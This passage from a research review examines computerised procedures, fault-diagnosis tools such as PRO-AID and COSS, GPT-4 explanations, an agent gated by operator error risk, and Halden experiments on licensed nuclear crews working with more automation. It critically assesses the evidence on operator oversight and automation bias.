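Another case concerned when to stop safety injection, the decision that went wrong at Three Mile Island. One criterion required a measurement to be "stable or increasing". It was falling slightly because the plant was cooling down, so the computer evaluated the criterion as unmet. The crew went through the loop of steps twice with the same result. The shift engineer concluded from other displays that injection was no longer needed. The crew checked again and stopped it, ready to restart it if necessary. A literal reading of the paper procedure would have given the same answer as the computer, but operators using paper are freer to interpret a phrase like "stable".

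In the remaining case, the plant was not allowed to cool faster than 55 degrees an hour. COMPRO calculated that the average rate over the past hour was within this limit and recommended releasing steam to cool the plant. The board operators saw that the recent rate was above 60 and that cold injection water was already cooling the plant quickly. After a discussion, the crew rejected the recommendation.

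The hourly average misleads when cooling speeds up. For example, if a plant cools by 10 degrees in one half-hour and 35 in the next, the average for that hour is 45 degrees an hour, which is within the limit of 55. But the plant is now cooling at 70 degrees an hour, and if that continues, the average over the past hour will exceed the limit in 12 minutes.

These three cases do not show that crews reliably catch the computer's mistakes. The instructor said other crews in the same situation had followed the recommendation and cooled the plant faster, which he considered wrong. The training manager knew of at least one crew that had followed an inappropriate action without noticing. The study also had no comparison group and did not measure performance.

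In two of the three cases, someone other than the supervisor found the problem. Operators told Roth and O'Hara that they saw no need to check COMPRO by reading its sub-steps, because they assumed it processed the logic correctly. They preferred to compare its results with the readings on the control panels. This is a better check, because rereading the software's logic would not reveal a faulty sensor. But it works only if the people at the panels know what the supervisor is doing.

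The computerised procedure system, COMPRO, made it harder for crew members to keep each other informed. With paper procedures, the supervisor has to ask the operators for readings, so everyone hears how far the procedure has got. With COMPRO, the control room was quieter. During one steam line break, the board operators spotted the break early and closed valves to isolate it, but did not tell the supervisor. By the time he reached the step that checked for a break, the readings were normal, and he never learned that one had occurred. Several crews said that communication was poor at first but had improved by the fourth day. One supervisor began announcing the problem and the current goal in his own words instead of reading out steps, and his crew found this clearer.

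Supervisors reported less mental work and faster progress. The plant's managers wanted crews to finish the first procedure in ten minutes, because a ruptured steam generator tube leaves only about 20 minutes to equalise the pressure on its two sides. Board operators had more time to watch the plant. But supervisors now had to make a deliberate effort to keep the others informed, and one said he sometimes had to repeat an instruction before the board operators paid attention.

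### Controlled comparisons

Experiments comparing paper and computerised procedures have given mixed results. *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)* (Converse, 1995) tested eight pairs of licensed operators, who made fewer errors with the computer than with paper but took longer. Le Blanc and colleagues point out that Converse counted looking ahead in the paper procedure as an error. This favoured the computer, which did not allow operators to look ahead, even though doing so is good practice. Le Blanc and colleagues also cite a 2009 experiment by Huang and Hwang, in which computerised procedures reduced errors but did not change operators' workload or their awareness of the situation.

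In *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures*, Hall, Boring and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 27 people to the three IEEE types on a simplified reactor simulator. Each person tried three times to start the reactor and three times to handle a loss of feedwater. Average workload on a ten-point scale was 5.8 with Type 1, 5.1 with Type 2 and 4.7 with Type 3. Type 2 users tripped the reactor least often. They also reported better awareness of the situation than Type 3 users in the startup task, but the difference across both tasks was not significant.

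Hall and colleagues suggest that Type 2 may be the best compromise, but their evidence is weak. Twenty-five of the participants came from a laboratory's intern programme, and 19 had no experience of nuclear operations. The analysis also treated repeated attempts by the same person as separate observations, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

### AutoGraph

*AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes software that carries out the steps of a written procedure by clicking through the control room screens as an operator would. It relies on a knowledge graph, which stores the name and position of each screen element and links it to the elements it opens. The researchers built the graph by hand from a simulator's screens and recordings of people's clicks.

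To check a steam pressure, for example, AutoGraph matches the name in the procedure to an item in the graph. It follows the links from the start screen through a menu and a plant system to the right diagram, clicking on each in turn. The graph is not a trained model, but the researchers propose combining it with a fault classifier that uses machine learning.

The researchers compared AutoGraph with six graduate students on a simulator of the HTR-PM, a Chinese gas-cooled plant with two reactors. The five tasks had 29 steps, each asking whether a displayed value matched a given number. AutoGraph was faster on every task, and the difference was statistically significant. But the students also had to mark a card before and after each action, a routine that nuclear plants use to prevent skipped steps, so the comparison exaggerates the software's advantage. The researchers also report that AutoGraph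 identified steps needing several clicks with 100% accuracy. This is true almost by definition, because they classify a step as needing several clicks whenever its path through the graph has several clicks.

No licensed operators took part, and the tasks included no alarms, accidents or control actions. A wrong click on a control could start or stop equipment, which is more serious than losing a few seconds by opening the wrong screen while looking for a reading. The researchers did not test how an operator would supervise or stop AutoGraph, or whether anyone watching would notice that a reading came from a failed sensor.

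## Fault-diagnosis software and language models for reactor operators

At Beznau, a failed sensor misled the procedure software. Fault-diagnosis software is meant to identify the failed instrument or component first. Symptom-based procedures can keep a core safe without that diagnosis, but sometimes only by shutting the reactor down. Ulrich, Lew and colleagues explain in *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (2015) that some upsets have a milder remedy, but the crew must work out the cause from scattered instruments before the plant reaches the protection system's limits. If the diagnosis takes too long, the reactor can trip unnecessarily.

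The Computerized Operator Support System (COSS), built at Idaho National Laboratory, combines an alarm display, computerised procedures, diagrams of the plant's pipes and a module that recommends actions. Its diagnoses come from PRO-AID, an Argonne National Laboratory program that relies on physics and logical rules. Engineers fit some of PRO-AID's parameters to plant data, but it is not a machine-learning classifier.

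### How PRO-AID finds a fault

PRO-AID compares the plant's readings with equations that describe a healthy plant. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, illustrate this with the Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL), an Argonne facility that circulates liquid sodium. In one of its heat exchangers, hot sodium on its way to a filter warms the cooler sodium coming back. The heat that one stream loses should equal the heat that the other gains. The difference between the two is a residual, which in simplified form is:

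residual = hot flow × (hot inlet − hot outlet temperature) − cold flow × (cold outlet − cold inlet temperature)

In an invented example, both flows are 1 unit. The hot stream cools from 300 to 200°C and the cold stream warms from 150 to 250°C, so the residual is 100 − 100 = 0. If the thermometer at the hot outlet reads 10 degrees too high, the hot stream appears to cool by only 90 degrees, and the residual becomes −10. Either a reading is wrong or the exchanger has a fault, but this equation alone cannot show which.

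PRO-AID narrows down the possible faults using several overlapping equations. Some of these replace a reading with a "virtual sensor", a value calculated from other measurements. In the METL test, staff added 10°C to the signal from TC 117, the thermocouple at the hot outlet, and five residuals moved away from zero.

| Equation | Thermocouple replaced by a calculated value | Mismatch after the change |
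|---|---|---|
| R1, heat balance | None | Yes |
| R2, heat transfer | None | Yes |
| R3, heat transfer | TC 114 | Yes |
| R4, heat transfer | TC 117 (inferred from the pattern of the others) | No |
| R5, heat transfer | TC 119 | Yes |
| R6, heat transfer | TC 116 | Yes |

The mismatch disappears only when the calculation leaves out TC 117. A fault in another thermocouple would have left a different equation unaffected, and a faulty flow meter should have affected all six. PRO-AID stores these patterns and looks for the fault that matches the evidence. If several faults fit, it assigns each a probability and produces a ranked list, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*.

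The residuals took about a minute to respond, because PRO-AID waits until a mismatch is too large to be measurement noise. A shorter wait would cause more false alarms. The method also assumes that if an equation still balances, the instruments that supply its values are working. But a small fault can be indistinguishable from noise, and two simultaneous faults could produce the same pattern of residuals as a different single fault. The METL test had one fault, which the staff had chosen.

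### A leak in the letdown line

The chemical and volume control system of a pressurised water reactor continuously draws off some of the coolant, cools and filters it, adjusts its boron and pumps it back. The outgoing flow is called letdown. Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2017), in *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)*, connected PRO-AID to a simulator of a working American plant and started a small leak in the letdown line with the reactor at full power. Events then ran as follows:

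1. PRO-AID detected a fault within 18 seconds. The plant's own alarms do not reach their limits until 26 minutes after such a leak begins.
2. PRO-AID placed the fault somewhere between an isolation valve and the coolant filters. With the instruments available, it could not locate the fault more exactly or tell a leak from a blockage.
3. COSS coloured the suspect components yellow-green on the pipe diagram and described the fault in a text window.
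4. COSS recommended the procedure for a loss of letdown and showed it on the screen with live readings.
5. The procedure directed the operators to isolate the letdown line and keep the reactor running. COSS could not carry out the steps itself. Earlier versions could, but the researchers left that function out because they doubted that regulators would allow it.

Step 2 shows how much a diagnosis depends on a plant's instruments. If leaks are three times as common as blockages and either would reduce the measured flow equally, even the best software can only give a 75% chance of a leak and a 25% chance of a blockage. A pressure gauge just upstream could help tell them apart, because a blockage raises the pressure there and a leak lowers it. In this scenario the ambiguity did little harm, since COSS recommended the same procedure either way.

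The lead of almost 26 minutes is the project's most impressive result, but it comes from software running on simulated data. Ulrich and colleagues give no time for the crew's response to the leak and no false-alarm rate for normal operation. In a second scenario, a seal on one of the main coolant pumps leaked too little to set off any alarm. PRO-AID found the leak within a few seconds, and the operators checked the pump's pressures and confirmed the diagnosis within two minutes. That time comes from one crew, and there was no comparison crew working without COSS.

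### What three crews asked for

Two crews of three licensed operators tried COSS in August 2016, and a third crew from the same plant tried it a year later in the leak and seal scenarios. In 2016 each crew dealt with a failed temperature controller using three control boards: the plant's existing board, a modern digital one, and a digital one with COSS. The failure reduced the cooling of the letdown flow until two valves closed automatically, at 135°F and 138°F. PRO-AID did not run live that year, so the researchers programmed the display with diagnoses it had made earlier from recorded simulator data.

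The results are the operators' opinions. In 2016 an independent specialist led a discussion after each scenario, and in 2017 the crew thought aloud as they worked. Nine operators are too few for statistical analysis, and Ulrich and colleagues note that many plants have fewer than 40 operators in total. Timing the 2016 crews would have shown little, because each crew faced nearly the same failure three times and would have improved with practice.

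The operators liked early warnings and live readings inside the procedure. They did not want the software to act on the plant without their permission, and they wanted to keep physical switches for urgent actions such as tripping the reactor. They also asked to look ahead in the procedure, which the software in Converse's experiment had prevented.

Operators wanted to see how PRO-AID reached a diagnosis so they could check it. They preferred trend graphs to single numbers, but warned that too many graphs would bring "death by information". In the letdown scenario, they said, the display should have directed them to the reduced flow instead of colouring a whole stretch of pipe. This is a good criticism because a crew can check the flow reading, whereas the coloured pipe shows only the conclusion.

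The 2017 crew also tried a simpler version of COSS for the turbine, which used a few scripted checks instead of PRO-AID. When a sensor appeared faulty, this version replaced its reading with an estimate and notified the operators in a text message. That would have helped with a failed sensor like the one at Beznau. But if the software is wrong, it removes a correct reading from the screen, and operators who miss the message won't know that the number is an estimate.

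The crew asked for a delay between fault messages to prevent the floods that ordinary alarms produce. Ulrich and colleagues thought this unnecessary because a diagnosis gives a single cause in place of many alarms. Their answer assumes the diagnosis is right and there is only one fault.

Operators also worried that a wrong diagnosis could hold their attention on a healthy component while the real fault developed elsewhere. The researchers replied that operators can dismiss a COSS warning, and that the display shows the suspect component among its neighbours, which makes a mistake easier to see. They did not test this. In every scenario they describe, the diagnosis was correct or merely imprecise, so the study does not show how often a crew would reject a wrong one.

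### Adding a language model

COSS could point to a fault but could not answer questions about it. Dave and colleagues added GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's leading language model, a type of machine-learning software that produces text. Their system divides the work among three parts:

- PRO-AID supplies the residuals and the diagnosis.
- A symbolic engine, which is an ordinary program, stores the links between equations, sensors, components and faults. It calculates statistics from recent readings and selects the information that GPT-4 receives.
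- GPT-4 puts this information into sentences. An operator can ask it for the current diagnosis, for an analysis of one sensor or for anything else about the system. None of these functions operates equipment.

The symbolic engine is meant to prevent hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model generates as if they were fact. Dave and colleagues describe how the engine controls what goes into GPT-4, but they describe no check on the sentences that come out. The Argonne press release that Enlit World quotes is therefore too strong in saying that the engine "acts to eliminate hallucinations".

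In their METL results, GPT-4 correctly identified the fault in TC 117 and listed the mismatched equations with their sensors. When the researchers asked why it had ruled out the other faults, its reply was that each would have produced a different pattern. This was true, but the reply did not include the patterns, so an operator could not have checked it.

GPT-4's answers about individual sensors were weaker. For TC 117, it described a sudden rise in the average and spread of the readings and concluded that there might be a fault. For TC 119, a healthy sensor, it described a rising average and readings that were "becoming less consistent over time", but concluded that the sensor was operating normally. Both conclusions were right, but the one about TC 119 did not follow from GPT-4's description. PRO-AID's physics supported the diagnosis of TC 117, but GPT-4 interpreted the statistics by itself.

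The demonstration covered one fault and a handful of answers, and no operators took part in an evaluation. Other papers have tested such combinations more broadly. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) reports high accuracy on 60 questions about a nuclear system. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) reports less encouraging results. In one of its tests, a language model chooses from a list of faults in a simulated chemical plant, with or without a suggestion from a diagnostic tool. The paper's subtitle calls the outcome "unrealized complementarity", meaning that the model and tool together achieved less than they could have.

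Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, contrasts the 94% accuracy that AI engineers may consider good with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. At 94% accuracy, a model gives 60,000 wrong answers in a million. An advisory model need not meet the nuclear figure alone if the operator and the protection system catch its errors. But the safety argument then depends partly on how often operators catch them, which the COSS studies did not measure.

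### Showing an uncertain diagnosis

The best-documented recent design for showing operators a machine's diagnosis comes from South Korea. Cho and Lee (2026) presented it at the PSAM 18 risk-assessment conference in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*. A machine-learned model may behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training data, a faulty instrument can cause a wrong diagnosis, and the model may perform worse in a real plant than in the simulator that supplied the data. Because of these weaknesses, Cho and Lee designed a screen that helps an operator judge the diagnosis before choosing a procedure.

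A yellow panel shows the main result, which is a procedure number and the name of the condition. Selecting it opens a list of other candidates with confidence levels, and choosing one updates the rest of the screen. Another panel shows the time left before the reactor would trip. A plant diagram uses red, orange and yellow to mark the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis. A table shows whether the plant meets each entry condition of the proposed procedure, with a warning if a relevant sensor appears faulty. Selecting any item brings up the readings, limits and trends behind it.

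The table of entry conditions is the most useful part because it checks the diagnosis against the procedure's criteria. The coloured diagram is weaker evidence because a contribution shows only which readings influenced the model's answer, whereas PRO-AID's equations link each reading to a physical cause.

Two details of the layout could work against its purpose. The alternatives stay hidden until the operator asks for them, so a hurried operator may see only one answer. A button beside that answer leads directly to the matching procedure. The Beznau supervisor opened the wrong procedure with a similar button, and only a trial can show whether the entry-condition table would prevent such a mistake. Cho and Lee have built the interface but leave connecting it to a simulator and testing it with operators to future work.

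### Limiting an agent by the operator's risk of error

Xiao, Tong and colleagues, who also developed AutoGraph, propose a more ambitious system in *NuHF-Claw* (2026). The system is an agent, meaning software that pursues a task through several steps, and it adjusts how freely it acts according to the calculated risk that the operator will make a mistake.

A machine-learning classifier first identifies the event from plant data, and AutoGraph maps the procedure onto the control room screens. A language model then writes code for ACT-R, a computer simulation of human perception, memory and movement, which estimates how long an operator would need. KRAIL, a second program built on a language model, estimates the chance of a thinking error from factors such as task complexity. A safety gate combines that chance with the risk of running out of time. If the combined risk is low, the agent may help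 the operator find the right screen. If it is high, the agent may only suggest actions, explain the risk and wait for approval.

The time estimate follows a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.28. The chance of finishing too late is then:

1 − Φ(ln(time available ÷ median time needed) ÷ 0.28)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an operator typically needs 10 minutes and has 15, the chance of being late is about 7%. With 20 minutes it falls to about 0.7%.

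These probabilities cover the operator's errors but not the agent's, so the gate could let through a wrong suggestion to a rested operator with plenty of time. The gate also requires approval just when the operator is overloaded, which is safer than letting the agent act without it but adds to the operator's load.

Speed is another difficulty. KRAIL needs up to 150 seconds to assess a complex situation, about as long as Frederick took to throttle the injection pumps at Three Mile Island.

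Xiao and colleagues recorded graduate students performing shutdown procedures on a simulator. They give the number of students as three in one place and six in another. Six fits better with their total of about three hours of recordings, since each session lasted 20 to 40 minutes. They report that the simulated times closely matched the students' mouse movements and that questionnaires supported the workload estimates. These results test the model of the operator, but they do not show that the gate restrains unsafe recommendations, because they include no case of the gate stopping bad advice and no trial of people using the agent.

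### What American plants use now

Language models have spread quickly through the offices of the American nuclear industry. According to an October 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), companies had offered AI to nearly all of the country's 94 reactors during the year, and the offers were accepted at most of them. The article said the two main products "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

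The Californian company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, in August 2026. A worker types a question, and the software searches the plant's private servers for the answer. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that three industry bodies, including the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, helped to develop and validate it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, early users in a six-month pilot included Constellation Energy, which owns 21 reactors. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reports that an earlier Atomic Canyon tool went to the Diablo Canyon plant in California, where the plant's owner announced it as the first on-site generative AI at an American nuclear plant.

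The other product comes from Nuclearn, which has more than 65 American partners. Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development* describes software that helps staff write and classify work orders, prepare engineering evaluations and judge whether a plant change needs the NRC's approval. Nuclearn is also working with the simulator company GSE Solutions to add AI to operator training, according to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*. That work involves operators, but not a running reactor.

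Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects regulation and risk to keep AI from making operating decisions even in the long term, according to *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *IEEE Spectrum* article. Bye adds a practical reason: an engineer reading a search result at a desk has time to check it and is not controlling the reactor in the meantime. Paperwork can still affect safety, because a wrong maintenance instruction may leave a hidden fault that the operators discover only when they need the equipment.

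Some people want AI to do much more than advise operators. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*, whose headline mentions replacing people in power plants, reports that a US Department of Energy scientist presented the International Atomic Energy Agency with a vision of AI shaping nuclear energy. Machine-learned reactor control is part of that debate. The case for better advice is more modest but stronger, because experienced staff are leaving the industry and the letdown leak shows that software can find some faults long before the alarms sound. Argonne hopes to offer PRO-AID to both old and new plants, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* PRO-AID's diagnoses do not need a language model, so a plant could use them without accepting the risk of invented explanations.

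Whether today's assistants count as advising operators depends on how people use them as well as on what the software can do. Bye warns that someone could connect a system for searching past events to one that advises operators in the control room. The search system would then need the same scrutiny as any other control room adviser. Even without such a connection, it becomes a source of advice if a shift technical advisor looks up a past event during an emergency and reads the answer to the supervisor.

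## Experiments on licensed reactor operators working with more automation

When software takes over more of a crew's work, routine tasks should go faster and with fewer mistakes, but people who do less of the work may lose track of the plant and cope worse when the software fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. If it holds in control rooms, adding automation makes rare emergencies more dangerous even though it makes ordinary shifts easier.

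Laboratory experiments, most of them on students, support the trade-off, but experiments on reactor crews at Halden in Norway mostly do not. Researchers disagree about whether the Halden crews faced the kind of failure needed to test it.

### The evidence for a trade-off

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments on tasks such as process control, air traffic control and the control of drones. In each experiment, people did the same task with at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers worked with ranks. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, and gave tied ranks to results that did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. Leaving ties aside:

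τ = (pairs of conditions in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Three degrees of automation can be compared in three pairs. If performance improves with each increase in automation, τ is 3/3 = 1. If one pair goes the other way, τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Tau therefore measures how consistently a result follows the degree of automation, but not how large the change is.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
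|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand, after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Second task, after the breakdown | 3 | 0 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The improvement in routine work was clear (p < 0.001), and the harm after a breakdown was significant (p = 0.03). The result for situation awareness (knowing what state the system is in and where it is heading) was just within the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.049), while the result for workload was just outside it (p = 0.056).

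The harm appeared greatest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Six experiments compared automation that did not choose actions with automation that did. Their average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if manual takeover is a serious concern. COMPRO, the Beznau procedure software, already goes beyond analysing information because it proposes the next step.

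However, only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Their values of τ were −0.82 and −1.00. Both experiments came from Manzey's research group, and Onnasch co-authored them. A critical boundary is plausible, but two experiments from one group are weak evidence for a design rule.

The participants are another limitation. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone but students. Two tested military personnel, one tested air traffic controllers and one tested airline pilots. With more automation, routine performance improved in the pilots' experiment, fell in one of the military experiments and did not change significantly in the other two. Only the controllers' experiment measured performance after the automation failed, and it found no significant effect.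 So before the Halden results, there was almost no evidence about how more automation affects experts' performance when they take over after a failure.

### Four studies from the Halden programme

Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) runs the Halden laboratory, where licensed crews work on full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole plant. OECD NEA's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project* lists the Canadian nuclear regulator and the reactor supplier Framatome among the participants. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four of the programme's older studies, all of which used conventional automation.

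In the 1998 study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six realistic scenarios by how much automation they involved. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the sorting by counting the automatic devices at work in each scenario and measuring how long they were active. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. "More automation" is easy to define for a single aid in a laboratory, but it may have no clear meaning in a plant where many automatic devices work at once.

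In the 2009 study, software took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and the operators stepped in when something failed. Experts searched the records for times when operators had lost track of events and judged that they probably had in 17 of 144 cases. After examining those cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. But the study did not vary the degree of automation, so it cannot show whether operators would have lost track less often with less automation.

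Two experiments in 2002 varied the level of automation by automating procedures. The first used a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. More automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on the handling of failures, situation awareness or workload. This is weak evidence about crews because the published statistics match a sample of only six participants, who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure software. One table in the 2018 slides lists them as licensed operators, but another slide describes them as mostly engineers.

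### Eight crews and a stuck valve

The second experiment of 2002 started the argument. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) published it in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* as a direct test of the lumberjack effect, although it wasn't designed as one. Eight crews of three worked on a simulator of a boiling water reactor. Each crew carried out procedures in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of software support. The software, COPMA, belongs to the same family as the system Converse tested in 1995.

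Every scenario involved a pressure relief valve that stuck open, as at Three Mile Island, and ran in three phases:

1. For about 30 minutes the crew tested the pressure relief system. They opened and closed 16 pilot valves, which control the larger relief valves, and checked that each relief valve closed. One did not. The conditions for the next step were then unmet, so the software could not continue. The crew could solve the problem by closing a block valve paired with the stuck one.
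2. A new disturbance, such as a leak or a pump trip, brought the relief system into action. The crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.
3. The reactor tripped automatically, the relief system operated again, and the crew had to close the block valve once more.

The stuck valve was in a different place in each of the four versions, and so was the disturbance that followed.

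| Measure | Result with more automation | Does it fit the lumberjack effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | No significant change | No |
| Task performance score | No significant change | No |
| Workload | No significant change | No |
| Situation awareness questionnaire | Better | No, the opposite |
| Operators' ratings of their own out-of-the-loop difficulties | More difficulty | Yes |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Worse | Yes |

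Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying predictions from simple tasks to complex work.

### The reply and the counter-reply

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues welcomed an experiment with real crews but rejected its conclusion. Their main objection is that the crews dealt with a failed valve while the procedure software kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns automation that stops working, suggests a wrong step or does not report something critical. Software that keeps working while a crew deals with broken equipment could well improve the crew's response.

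The objection is only partly right, because from the crew's point of view automation was lost when the software reached a step it could not carry out and left them to find a solution. In the Beznau case, COMPRO similarly applied its rules correctly, but the reading came from a failed sensor and COMPRO proposed the wrong procedure. The Halden scenarios contained no wrong recommendation, so they show little about automation bias, which is the main risk with software that gives advice.

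The two sides also disagree about situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated the importance of eight plant measurements, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' judgements. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The ratings may also miss confusion that a crew had during the scenario but resolved by the end.

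The Halden researchers defended the questionnaire by saying that the valve fault ran through the whole scenario, so operators had to keep it in mind. They also wanted to avoid stopping the simulator to ask questions. The questionnaire was a cheaper substitute for eye tracking, which had correlated at about 0.5 with a stop-and-ask method in two earlier studies. That correlation supports eye tracking but not the questionnaire.

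The improvement may also be less certain than it looks. The upward trend explained 30% of the variation in the scores (p = 0.01), but the calculation appears to treat the 22 operators as independent, although they worked in eight crews. Operators in the same crew experienced the same events, which may have made their answers similar. These results do not justify concluding that automation made the crews more aware of the plant.

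The operators' ratings support the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight. The Halden researchers replied that unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation could explain the ratings, and that experiments would be unnecessary if opinions were enough. Either explanation is possible, but the operators may also have found the work harder with more automation and made up for it with extra effort, which a performance score would not show.

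Eight crews are also a small sample for concluding that an effect is absent. Suppose more automation raised the share of crews that mishandle a failure from 5% to 20%. All eight crews would handle it correctly 17% of the time (0.8⁸), compared with 66% at the lower rate (0.95⁸), so a perfect record would hardly settle which rate was true. Response times provide more information than a count of failures, but crews differ in speed for many reasons.

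The Halden researchers reasonably addressed this by adding data from two more scenarios, which gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). That makes a large effect unlikely in this kind of work, but there could still be a smaller one, or one that appears only in rare events.

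The last objection is that the experiment did not compare routine work with work during a failure, so it could test only half of the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning classified its finding of no effect on performance inconsistently. A table in their 2018 paper listed it as a result for routine work, but their 2020 article treated it as a result for performance during a failure. A scenario that combines a routine test, a broken valve and stalled software could plausibly count as either, which suggests that the division between "routine" and "failure" is too simple for a working plant.

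On balance, the meta-analysis supports the trade-off for simple tasks in which automation helps and then becomes unavailable. In the Halden experiment, automating a procedure did not noticeably slow or worsen eight crews' response to broken equipment, which is a narrower claim than the one in its title. A designer could reasonably use this result to reject the idea that every increase in automation harms a crew, but it would be weak support for letting software choose a crew's actions without testing what happens when the choice is wrong.

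### Displays that show what the automation is doing

If operators lose track because they can't see what the automation is doing, showing them its activity should help. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three full-scope simulator experiments that tested this idea with licensed crews.

In the first two experiments, the displays showed the workings of automatic devices attached to individual parts of the plant. There were five kinds:

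- Interlocks block certain actions in situations where they would be unsafe.
- Controllers hold quantities such as power, temperature and pressure at their targets.
- Limitations keep quantities within their normal operating range.
- Protections act when a value important to safety reaches its limit.
- Automatic programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order.

Both experiments appeared to confirm that the displays helped crews perform better. The displays may have helped by showing what the automation was doing. For example, if a tank is leaking, an automatic controller may open the supply valve wider to keep the level steady. The level gauge then looks normal, so an operator who sees only the gauge will miss the leak. Seeing how far the controller has opened the valve would give the operator a clue that something is wrong.

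In the third experiment, software carried out procedures and controlled the plant, while separate displays showed what it was doing. This time the benefits did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency can be highly effective when automation is hidden in a plant's components, but that designers should not assume it works for software agents that take over whole tasks.

The warning is sensible, but the third experiment does not explain its result, because it changed both the automation and the way the displays presented it. Watching software work through a procedure may take attention that operators need for the plant, or these particular displays may have been poor. The small number of crews may also have hidden a real benefit. If having few crews is a reason to doubt the lumberjack results, it is also a reason to doubt these experiments, including the two that came out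 well. The transparency research won a human factors prize while the lumberjack article drew repeated criticism, although both came from the same laboratory and used comparable methods.

### Too few crews and too many kinds of failure

Licensed operators are hard to recruit for experiments because they work shifts and spend much of their remaining working time in training. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators* gives this as the reason for testing 23 male students, with an average age under 20, in a study of fatigue among nuclear operators, and acknowledges that the results may not carry over to professionals. Researchers at Halden do recruit licensed operators, but only in small numbers. They try to compensate by running each crew through every condition, which removes some of the effect of differences between crews but also gives each crew several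 chances to learn.

Learning between scenarios matters because people often miss the first failure of an automatic system and catch later ones. All four Halden scenarios had a stuck relief valve, so a crew might have expected it by the second scenario. The researchers reported that this happened less than one would think. Some crews never found the block-valve solution, and others found it late or did not use it promptly the next time. This variation suggests that the task was realistic, but it also makes a modest effect of automation harder to detect.

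Teamwork also complicates the comparison with laboratory studies. At Beznau it was often someone other than the supervisor who noticed that COMPRO was wrong. If automation makes one operator less aware of the plant but leaves a colleague free to watch it, the crew's performance may not change. The result would then depend on how the crew shares its work, and might not apply to a smaller crew using the same software.

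Experiments also differ in what they count as a failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that definitions have been either too narrow or too broad. They separate elementary failures, in which the automation itself loses power or has a programming error, from systemic failures, which arise from its connections with the rest of the plant. For example, a failed sensor may feed the automation false readings, or two automatic systems may work against each other. The leaking tank is also a systemic failure, because the controller hides the fault by working as designed. A third category covers breakdowns between people and automation, such as an operating mode that the display does not show.

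An operator who knows that software has stopped can take over, but if the software continues on a false reading, the operator must first realise that something is wrong. Readers can therefore infer little about the second situation from an experiment on the first, even if a meta-analysis puts both under the same heading.

Halden's newer experiments focus on systemic failures. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes a compact laboratory with a simulator of a small modular reactor, which the researchers use with its original interface and automation. In their scenarios, the automation continues towards its normal targets after equipment has failed, hides the failure, or operates in conditions its designers didn't plan for. The researchers first want to find out whether such failures harm operators' performance, and then which remedies help.

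IFE's programme for a May 2025 meeting includes a second experiment in this series (IFE, 2024), and its programme for October 2026 lists a talk by Skraaning and colleagues called "Making Sense of Automation" (IFE, 2025). The experiments in this series resemble the failures that misled the Beznau crews more closely than the 2002 study did. But they test operators one at a time, which makes the effect of the automation easier to isolate but removes the colleagues who might have caught the mistake.

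## Aircraft collision avoidance: advice that pilots must follow

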